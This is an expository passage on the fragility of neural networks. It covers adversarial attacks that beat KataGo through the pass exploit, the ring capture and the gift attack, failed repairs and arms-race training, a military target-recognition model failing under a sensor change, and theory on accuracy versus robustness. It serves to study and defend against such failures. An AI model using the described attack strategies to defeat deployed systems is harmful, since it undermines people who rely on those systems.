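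The first successful attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left stones in an area that KataGo had effectively won, and KataGo passed without removing them. The area then earned no points under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and training the attacker took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hand-written rule against passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. However, the rule created a new weakness, because passing is the right move in some positions.

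They then trained a new attacker against the repaired KataGo. The attacker forms a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo misses numerous chances to save its stones. For most of the game, its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

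The table gives the attacker's results against KataGo without the rule about passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Johnson and Bullock recommend that AI systems take a second look when something may be wrong, but in this case about 2,400 times as much search reduced the attacker's wins by only a quarter.

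Training this attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. These players cannot be ranked on a single scale of strength, because KataGo beats professionals, professionals would beat those amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

Other superhuman Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the ring strategy from the attacker's games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player receives at the start. A human professional with that advantage would be practically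 certain to beat anyone.

Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years as a playing partner and to analyse games, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these faults. Strong opponents are unlikely to find such faults because they play good moves, and the ring strategy loses to anyone who understands it. KataGo's training had a similar limitation because its only opponent was another copy of itself.

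KataGo is still very hard to beat with ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) calls this the first official series win by a human over KataGo under such conditions. Shin said afterwards that he still wasn't confident he could beat it consistently with two stones. Before the match he had said that winning an even game against AI was currently impossible, according to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He lost the first game after his estimated chance of winning had briefly passed 99 per cent. Shin needed a two-stone head start, while an expert using the ring strategy could give KataGo nine stones and still win. The comparison is rough because the versions and settings of KataGo may have differed.

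*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, or getting better results than people or strong rival programs, from perfect play, or choosing a best move in every legal position. Researchers can check for perfect play in simple games such as Connect Four, where an exact solver can compute the best moves. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for an exact solver, so Wang and colleagues knew in advance that KataGo must have weak spots. Surprisingly, much less training than KataGo's was enough to find one that decides almost every game.

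KataGo's competence therefore depends on its job, consistent with the earlier argument about operating distributions. It is an excellent partner for someone who wants to improve at Go, but it would be a bad choice to defend a large cash prize against anyone who had time to study it.

### Repairs that stopped only the old attack

Training on examples of these rings did not fully fix KataGo, which suggests that it had not lost only because they were unfamiliar. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, with about half as much computing as before, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits.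 It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again, along with two others. They expected Go to be a favourable case because an attacker has few legal moves, the programs are far better than people, and even novices can quickly learn to defend against the ring strategy.

Researchers first attacked newer versions of KataGo, which had trained on more ring positions. They also found an unrelated fault in the December 2023 version. An attacker could induce KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then rely on the rule against repeating a board position to stop it from capturing back. This "gift attack" won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, a level at which KataGo is superhuman, and took 6 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training.

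For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, which was its opponent in 18 per cent of the training games, and then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to attackers it had already faced, but it still lost to new ones.

The third defence was to use a different kind of network. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which build up their assessment of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which would then fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players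 at 32,768 visits, but it too lost to ring attacks.

The table shows how often newly trained ring attackers beat each defended program. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of its work.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
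| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Training on attacks did help, because it can increase the computing needed for a new attack. One new attacker beat the KataGo from the arms race in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, after less than 5 per cent as much computing as that KataGo had needed. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent, and more training didn't help. The attacker that won 42 per cent at the highest setting had used 26 per cent as much computing as its opponent. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that far more such training would make attacks require an impractical amount of computing. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them in their arms race.

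A lack of examples cannot be the whole explanation. The rings in the new attacks differ from the old ones in size, position and the stones inside them. To a person these differences are subtle and make the defence no harder, but programs trained on many rings still misjudged the new ones. They had apparently learned to handle particular patterns without learning the general rule that a surrounded ring can die. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because an opponent with the same strength and habits gives a program little reason to explore unusual positions.

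Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) attempted another repair in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, building a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The original attacker played it in 720 games, starting from 24 positions that already contained rings. The attacker succeeded in 23.9 per cent of games, compared with 70.4 per cent against a similar network without transformer layers. The new network also judged more accurately which player would end up owning the stones. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it. This matters because KataGo also did well against the old attacker after its first repair, then lost nearly half its games to a retrained one.

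### A missile detector and a new sensor

A network can fail when conditions change, even if nobody is trying to make it fail. One reason is that it may rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer, which Geirhos and others discussed as shortcut learning in 2020. For example, a network may recognise cows by the grass around them. Suppose that 98 per cent of the cow photographs in a collection show grass, and only 2 per cent of the other photographs do. A network that responds to grass and ignores animals gets 98 per cent of the collection right.

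The network scores the same 98 per cent on photographs held back from the same collection, because grass and cows appear together there too. It would get every picture wrong if shown only cows on beaches. To expose the shortcut, a tester has to use pictures that separate cows from grass, such as cows on sand and empty meadows. This is easy and needs no sophisticated attack program, but the tester must first suspect that grass matters. Rewording a prompt can similarly expose shortcuts in a language model.

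A US Air Force case shows how badly a change of conditions can affect a system, although it is less clear that a shortcut was to blame. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then an assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukraine defense* (2021), which includes a news round-up, listed the report on 13 December 2021.

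Simpson described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. In the first task, the program used data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. In the second, it used data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate on the second task "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

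The 90 per cent in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers while it was getting about three-quarters of them wrong. Simpson gave no success rate from before the change, and Defense One reports only that the program performed well when all the conditions were perfect, so the size of the drop is unknown. It also doesn't report how many images the test used or what counted as an accurate answer. The case is good evidence that a system can fail without any drop in its confidence, but the 25 per cent figure is a spoken estimate, not a published result.

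Such overconfidence can do more harm than the errors alone. If a program gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence, anyone who relies on it will expect about ten mistakes, but at 25 per cent accuracy there would be 75. KataGo's estimates were just as misleading while the attacker surrounded its rings. Having a person check only the low-confidence answers would have caught few of the errors in either case.

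The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed in what Defense One calls a "subtle tweak". A missile seen from above has a different outline from one seen at a slant, and the two images could differ in almost every pixel. This is distribution shift, and it counts as fragility only if the change is small or irrelevant by some reasonable standard. It might be for an analyst who can recognise a missile from any angle, but it is very large by the measures used for adversarial examples.

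Simpson blamed the wrong training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted in the article, likewise says that brittleness arises when training data contains too much from one vantage point and too little from others. A program that has learned only from oblique views might be unable to recognise a missile from above, which would be a simple gap in its training. Or it may have learned a shortcut, relying on something incidental in the oblique images, such as a typical background, when the missile itself was a better cue. It isn't clear from the published account which happened. Testers could find out by keeping the sensor and angle the same and changing only the background.

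Whichever explanation is right, more tests with the first sensor would probably have missed the problem, which a single trial with the second sensor revealed. To find it, the Air Force only needed to list the sensors that the program might have to work with and try each one. It did not need to search for a worst case, as researchers did with image networks and KataGo.

Testing a network under each condition can be difficult. Developers of driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians and streetlights from every angle, but armed forces may have plenty of overhead images of a foreign missile and very few of any other kind. The shortage affects testing as much as training. More and more researchers use synthetic images to fill the gap, but a network could then learn a new shortcut by relying on some detail that the artificial missiles share and real ones lack.

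## Do more accurate networks tend to be less fragile?

If fragility measured incompetence, networks that make fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs should also lose less accuracy when the inputs change. Researchers have checked this by comparing hundreds of networks. The more accurate networks usually remain more accurate after a natural change, such as a switch to photographs from a new source. But making a network less fragile to changes chosen by an attacker usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

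### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from decades-old statistical methods to modern neural networks, each on one collection of pictures. They measured each model's accuracy on held-back pictures from that collection and on pictures with a distribution shift, then plotted the second accuracy against the first, with one point per model.

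For most shifts the points lay close to a straight line. Replacing each accuracy with its position on a bell curve gave the best fit. On this scale, 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes 2. The table gives R², the share of the variation the line accounts for.

| Familiar pictures | Shifted pictures | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a later imitation of the collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
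| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a later imitation | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

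On the CIFAR-10 imitation, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it only along the line.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model that produces such a line. Pictures of two classes form two round clouds in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. Its accuracy depends on how far the centre of each cloud lies from the boundary, in units of the cloud's spread. A distance of one unit gives 84 per cent accuracy, and two units give 98 per cent. If a shift brings the centres closer together and multiplies every such distance by 0.7, each classifier's position on the bell curve shrinks by the same factor, so the points form a line with a slope of 0.7. The shift may also push the centres in a random direction, but this hardly affects accuracy because, in a space with many dimensions, that direction is almost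 at right angles to the one the classifier relies on.

The next table applies the slope of 0.7, which Miller and colleagues used in a simulation, to five classifiers.

| Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Points lost | Mistakes multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 1.4 | 15 |

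The classifiers keep the same accuracy ranking after the shift, but whether the more accurate ones are less fragile depends on how the loss is measured. From the least to the most accurate classifier, the loss in percentage points first grows and then shrinks, while the factor by which errors multiply keeps growing. The best classifier loses the fewest percentage points, but its error rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000.

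### Robustness beyond the trend

Because accuracy and robustness are so closely linked, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to separate them. In the paper's example, one model's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent under a shift, and another's falls from 90 to 76 per cent. The second model is still slightly more accurate after the shift, although it has lost 14 points and the first only 5.

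Their solution was to fit a trend line to 78 ImageNet models that had no special training for robustness. For a model f with familiar accuracy acc₁(f), the line predicts a shifted accuracy β(acc₁(f)). If the model's actual shifted accuracy is acc₂(f), its effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

A model that scores 70 per cent where the line predicts 67 has an effective robustness of 3 points, and a model on the line has none.

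Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most methods designed to make networks robust gave little or no effective robustness to natural shifts. Training on far more data sometimes helped a little. One network that used 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the trend predicted a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same images did slightly worse than the trend predicted. People score about the same on ImageNetV2 as on the original, so the lost points do not simply reflect harder pictures.

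Measuring a network's fragility with artificially altered images revealed little about how it would cope with natural shifts, such as a new set of photographs. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to artificial defects such as noise and blur, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attack.

Adversarial training did help with one natural change. Taori and colleagues took neighbouring frames from videos, which look almost identical to people, and scored each network on the frame it handled worst. On one set of videos, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they were less fragile than their accuracy would predict. But adversarial training also lowered their accuracy on the original frames. For one common type of network, the adversarially trained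 versions scored on average 8.5 points lower than the ordinary version even on the worst frames.

Effective robustness therefore cannot be used to measure competence. It subtracts the performance under shift that a network's ordinary accuracy predicts, so two networks on the trend line both score zero even if one makes twice as many mistakes as the other. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes a similar correction for language models. Better models tend to do better on all unfamiliar test sets, so the paper compares results across these sets only after removing what performance on familiar text predicts.

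### Shifts that break the trend

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where accuracy on familiar data predicted very little about accuracy on the shifted data. In one test, models classified images of tissue from breast cancer patients by whether they contained tumour tissue. The shifted images came from a hospital that was not in the training data and used different staining and imaging methods. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent (no better than guessing) to 95 per cent on the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

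Random noise on CIFAR-10 pictures was another exception, with an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the pictures. This agrees with the cloud model, in which the line is straight only if the shift stretches the clouds evenly in all directions.

The correlation can even become negative, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst after the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this. Memorising wrong labels can make a network fragile to attack, as in Nakkiran's example of black and white images, and here it can also do harm without an attacker.

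Misleading cues, such as the grass around cows, should have a similar effect, but the straight lines seemed to suggest that this seldom happens in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the usual test sets show a rising trend because they leave out the shifts that would make such cues mislead the network. Salaudeen told Stanford HAI, in *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, that researchers tend to assume that ordinary training on very large data sets guarantees accuracy in use.

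Pooling can also hide the harm. Suppose network A is 80 per cent accurate on familiar pictures and network B is 90 per cent. The shifted test set has 1,000 pictures, including 200 of cows on sand.

| Shifted pictures | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 ordinary scenes | 70% | 85% |
| 200 cows on sand | 60% | 40% |
| All 1,000 | 68% | 76% |

Judged by the total, the more accurate network handles the shift better, but it does much worse on the cows. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a program that searches for such groups of pictures, and found them in widely used test sets. A search through thousands of pictures would turn up some group like this by chance. The finding is more serious because the pictures in each group share recognisable content, so a network in use could encounter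 many of them in a row.

### One dependable feature and many weak ones

In the cloud model, accurate classifiers remain more accurate because the shift doesn't depend on how they work. But an attacker studies the classifier and chooses a direction that lowers its accuracy. Miller and colleagues note that the line can disappear in this case.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which high accuracy makes fragility unavoidable. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

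With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95 per cent of the time. A single weak feature gives the right label only 51 per cent of the time, but the average of all 10,000 gives it in 99.9 per cent of cases. An accurate classifier must therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who can move every feature by 2η = 0.06 can make all the weak features look as if they came from the other class. The same change is too small to flip the sign of the first feature, which is always +1 or −1.

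A classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy does badly under this attack, for a reason that takes only a few steps to follow:

1. In 5 per cent of ordinary examples the first feature is wrong and the weak features are right. The classifier makes mistakes on at most 1 per cent of all examples, so it can side with the first feature in at most a fifth of these cases.
2. Now the attacker reverses the weak features. In 95 per cent of attacked examples the first feature is right and the weak features are wrong. To the classifier they look just like the ordinary examples in step 1, but with the opposite label.
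3. The classifier therefore sides with the first feature in at most a fifth of these examples too. This time that is the correct answer, so it gets at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19 per cent of all attacked examples right.
4. In the remaining 5 per cent both kinds of evidence now point to the wrong label. The classifier could get some of these right only by making mistakes on easy ordinary examples, which would use up its allowance of mistakes for less benefit.

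If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under attack is at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ when p = 0.95. A classifier with 96 per cent ordinary accuracy can therefore get at most 76 per cent under attack, and one with 99.9 per cent can get at most 1.9 per cent. A classifier that uses only the first feature gets 95 per cent in both conditions, which is exactly the limit. More training data would not raise these limits, because the theorem covers every possible classifier.

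In this task, fragility is a sign of competence on ordinary inputs. Ranking the classifiers by robustness would place the one that makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 above the one that makes only 1. This is a stricter version of the earlier cats and dogs example, where the better evidence was also easier to fake.

One objection is that the attack changes the input too much. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that, in a two-feature version of the task, the altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples. The 10,000-feature version suggests why, since the first feature of a typical attacked example favours the true label by 19 to 1, but the weak features together favour the other label by about 66 million to 1. Someone who knew the task's statistics but not that there was an attacker would be right to change the answer. The attack is then more like turning a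 handwritten 9 into a 4 than like adding noise that leaves the digit readable.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) examines whether real pictures resemble this task by measuring how far apart pictures with different labels are. The distance between two pictures is the largest difference in any single pixel or colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

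| Collection | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The distances are for training pictures, after Yang and colleagues removed a few duplicates and very noisy pictures from the last two collections. In each collection, the classes are more than twice the attack size apart.

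Yang and colleagues prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever every possible picture of one class is at least 2r from every possible picture of another. The classifier gives each picture the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves a dog picture by less than r, it is still less than r from the dogs and more than r from everything else, so the label stays "dog". The theorem does not apply to the task by Tsipras and colleagues, where the classes overlap because the first feature is sometimes wrong and the others follow bell curves, which have no end. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness in image classification is not intrinsic.

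The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to build one. To find the nearest class, the classifier would have to know every possible picture of a dog, whereas a real network gets a few thousand examples. Wide separation is also a fairly weak condition when distance means the largest difference in any one value, because two unrelated photographs with thousands of values each will almost always differ a lot in at least one. The measurements show that attacks of the usual size don't turn a picture of one class into a picture of another, but they don't show that anyone can learn the robust classifier from the available pictures.

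Yang and colleagues also trained networks, and their 2020 results show how much the drop in ordinary accuracy from adversarial training varies. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary test pictures, then on attacked ones.

| Collection | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 99.2% / 59.8% | 99.3% / 97.2% |
| SVHN | 95.9% / 2.7% | 91.7% / 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% / 0.0% | 83.5% / 43.5% |
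| Restricted ImageNet | 93.5% / 7.9% | 90.3% / 82.3% |

Adversarial training did not lower ordinary accuracy on the handwritten digits, but lowered it by about ten points on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues found that it can raise ordinary accuracy when there are few training examples, especially on digits. The gain shrinks as the training set grows, and eventually becomes a loss.

The CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8 per cent of its own training pictures correctly, and 93 per cent when they were under attack. It could therefore be both accurate and robust on pictures it was trained on, and the problem seems to be that this robustness did not carry over to new ones. Yang and colleagues therefore added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training so that a network relies less on any one of them. For one robust training method on the house numbers, dropout raised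 ordinary accuracy from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent and accuracy under attack from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent. Since better training improved both figures, at least part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness came from the training method.

Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on familiar images, according to *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares 56 image classifiers. They include an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used type of network, with an accuracy of 76.19 per cent. Most of the models below that mark had adversarial training. The paper also tests how well the models detect pictures of a kind they have never seen. Up to the 76 per cent mark, more accurate models tended to be better at this (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above it, more accurate models tended to be very slightly worse (−0.08).

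### Is instability inevitable?

Several theorems seem to show that no amount of better training could help. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, reviews them and illustrates the main idea with points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Each point is labelled "north" or "south" by the sign of its first coordinate. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so on average the square of the first is 1/n. With 10,000 dimensions, at least 99 per cent of the points lie within 0.1 of the equator, while two random points are typically about 1.4 apart. A small push across the equator can therefore change almost any point's label.

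A point can be pushed across the boundary of the correct classifier for this task as easily as across any other classifier's, because nearly all the points lie near the boundary. The correct classifier is not unusually sensitive, since its score is just the first coordinate, which changes by no more than the point moves. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that adversarial examples can arise in a similar way in other systems whose outputs do not change steeply. In this task, however, a point that crosses the equator changes from north to south, so its new label is correct. To show that classifiers make mistakes, a theorem needs an altered input whose true label stays the same.

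The theorems in the survey rest on different assumptions about the classifier and the data. In the table, n is the number of inputs.

| Classifiers covered | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Not too concentrated in small regions | Most inputs have an adversarial example that is small relative to n |
| Any | Points on two spheres, one inside the other | A classifier that mislabels even a small constant share of a sphere is fooled, on average, by changes of about 1/√n |
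| Networks of a given design | Specially constructed | Some perfectly accurate networks are fragile and others robust, and their weights can be almost the same |
| Networks with a given number and size of layers | Specially constructed, with well-separated classes | Every accurate network is fragile, but a larger one can be accurate and robust |

Only the result in the top row rules out a robust classifier for its data, and it depends on the data being spread out. If the classes of real photographs are as well separated as Yang and colleagues measured, no such theorem can hold for them at the usual attack sizes. For the two spheres, a boundary halfway between them is both accurate and robust, but a network becomes robust only if it classifies almost every point correctly. The theorems about networks allow a robust solution and explain why an engineer might miss it. The chosen network may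 be too small, or a fragile solution may be so close to the robust one that measuring ordinary accuracy can't distinguish them.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) proved limits on the robustness of restricted classes of classifier, and suggested that classifiers are unstable because they are not flexible enough for hard tasks.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) put a number on the size a network needs in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Suppose that a network with p adjustable weights learns from n examples with d inputs each, and that the labels contain some random noise. Let L be the network's Lipschitz constant, the highest worst-case sensitivity it has anywhere. If the network fits the training labels better than the noise should allow, by a margin ε, then L must be at least roughly

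ε√(nd/p),

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor.

For the proof, Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a limited L has nearly the same value on almost all inputs when d is large. Such a function can hardly fit random noise in the labels. The chance that any one function fits the noise by the required margin is at most about exp(−ε²nd/L²), again ignoring constants. But training can choose among many functions, and their effective number grows roughly as exp(p). A fit becomes likely only when p is at least about ε²nd/L², and rearranging this gives the formula.

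CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. A network with 10 million weights has a lower limit of 3.9ε, and making it four times as large halves the limit. A network would need about 154 million weights to bring the limit down to ε.

These figures show how the limit changes with size, not how fragile a real network is. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives the bound with its constants, which include a factor of 1/512, so the sensitivity it guarantees for this example is tiny. That paper extends the law to networks with several outputs and to examples that depend on earlier ones, and *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes two of the original assumptions. The original law, however, covers only networks that have fitted noise. Size is also only a necessary condition for robustness, so a large network may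 still be fragile.

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which the University of Iowa announced in February 2026, compares networks with an ideal classifier. According to a shorter version, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, the smallest input change that alters a network's answer can be only 1/√d the size of the smallest change that alters the ideal classifier's, where d is the number of values in the input. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a change 55 times smaller would be enough.

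The comparison needs a classifier that is more robust than the network, so it supports the view that greater robustness is possible, even though the University's description of networks as fundamentally limited sounds like a proof that it isn't. The explanation by compression goes back to Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019), who also proposed a defence in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*. A second program would reconstruct a picture from the network's answer and compare it with the input. If the network calls a panda a bubble, the reconstruction should look nothing like the original. Adversarial training alone may not solve the problem. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey and colleagues (2026) find that networks with a structure that makes them easy to compress are more vulnerable, and remain so after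 adversarial training.

Tsipras and colleagues are cautious about treating human vision as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, because people score lower than networks on some image datasets. Networks may get their extra accuracy from fragile features that people ignore, in which case human vision shows only that a robust classifier can be fairly accurate.

If no classifier can be both accurate and robust on a task, a network's fragility is no evidence that another network could do better overall. If a robust network could be just as accurate, fragility does reveal a shortfall in competence, but for most photographs the comparison is with a network that nobody has yet managed to train.

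## How does sensitivity analysis work?

Sensitivity analysis is easiest to follow in an optimisation problem, where someone looks for the best plan that a set of limits allows. Suppose that a workshop makes x batches of one product and y batches of another, and wants to maximise its profit, 3x + 2y, subject to

x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 9, x ≤ 3 and y ≥ 0.

The best plan is x = 3 and y = 1, for a profit of 11. If the first limit rises from 4 to 5, the workshop can make one more batch of the second product, and the profit rises to 13. The profit's sensitivity to this limit is therefore 2 per unit. This is a local sensitivity, which holds only while the limit is between 3 and 5. Raising the limit above 5 adds no profit, because at x = 3 and y = 2 the workshop has also reached the second limit. If the limit falls below 3, the workshop makes only the first product, and each further unit of reduction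 lowers the profit by 3 instead of 2.

The table gives the sensitivity to each limit when the other two stay the same.

| Limit on | Current value | Profit per extra unit | Range in which this holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 4 | 2 | 3 to 5 |
| x | 3 | 1 | 1.5 to 4 |
| x + 3y | 9 | 0 | 6 and above |

The zero in the last row means that this limit has no effect at present, because the best plan uses only 6 of the 9 units. But once the limit on x + y reaches 5, the limit in the last row stops the profit from growing.

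The best plan can also be much more sensitive than the profit. Suppose the first product earns 2.1 per batch instead of 3, and this then falls to 1.9. The best plan jumps from (3, 1) to (1.5, 2.5), while the profit only falls from 8.3 to 7.85. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a set of notes from the University of Washington, warns that solutions to such problems can be extremely sensitive to changes in the data. A classifier's label can change just as abruptly when two of its scores are almost tied.

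*Linear Programming Notes VII* mentions the more laborious method of solving the whole problem again for every plausible value, such as each whole-dollar price between $100 and $120. This also works for a neural network, since anyone who can run it can change an input and run it again.

### Turning boundaries and random errors

Karlapalem's note refers to sensitivity studies in "optimization problems", but the book it cites, *Sensitivity Analysis for Neural Networks* (Yeung, Cloete and colleagues, 2010), is about neural networks. The book traces the subject to the 1960s, when Widrow studied how likely a network is to misclassify an input after its weights have changed slightly, for example because of imprecise machinery. It describes a geometrical and a statistical approach.

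The geometrical approach is to calculate how far a change in the weights turns the network's boundary. For example, a single unit might output "yes" if x₁ + 0.7x₂ is above zero and "no" otherwise. Its boundary is a straight line through the origin. If the hardware can store only whole numbers, it rounds 0.7 up to 1, and the line turns by 10 degrees, sweeping over a 10-degree wedge on each side of the origin. If inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction, the output changes for 20/360 of them, or 5.6 per cent. With more inputs to the unit, the circle of directions becomes a hypersphere, the equivalent of a sphere in many dimensions, but the share of outputs that change is still the angle divided by 180 degrees.

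Real inputs seldom fit a hypersphere, because each has its own range. Yeung and colleagues therefore also use a hyper-rectangle, a many-dimensional box whose sides match the inputs' ranges. They consider it especially suitable for multilayer perceptrons, ordinary networks with several layers, because each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs and fit inside such a box if they all lie between 0 and 1. A network's measured sensitivity can depend heavily on the ranges chosen. If x₁ varies evenly between −1 and 1 but x₂ only between −0.1 and 0.1, rounding the weight on x₂ from 0.7 to 1 changes just 0.75 per cent of the answers.

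The statistical approach treats the perturbations as random and gives the average-case sensitivity. Suppose a unit has the score 4x₁ − 2x₂, and each input has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variances add to (4 × 0.1)² + (2 × 0.1)² = 0.2, so the score typically changes by √0.2, or about 0.45. The same method works for errors in the weights, except that each error is multiplied by its input.

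Yeung and colleagues mostly use these methods to build networks rather than to grade them. An engineer can measure how strongly the output responds to each input and leave out the inputs that hardly affect it, so they need not be collected. The engineer can use the same test to find units inside the network to remove. It can also help in choosing training examples, because the examples where the output is most sensitive tend to lie near the boundary, where the network has most to learn. The closest the book comes to grading a network is a bound on its error for inputs near its training examples.

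High sensitivity is often desirable in these applications. A network that diagnoses diabetes should respond strongly to a patient's glucose level, and it would be useless if it were insensitive to all its inputs.

### The derivative at one point

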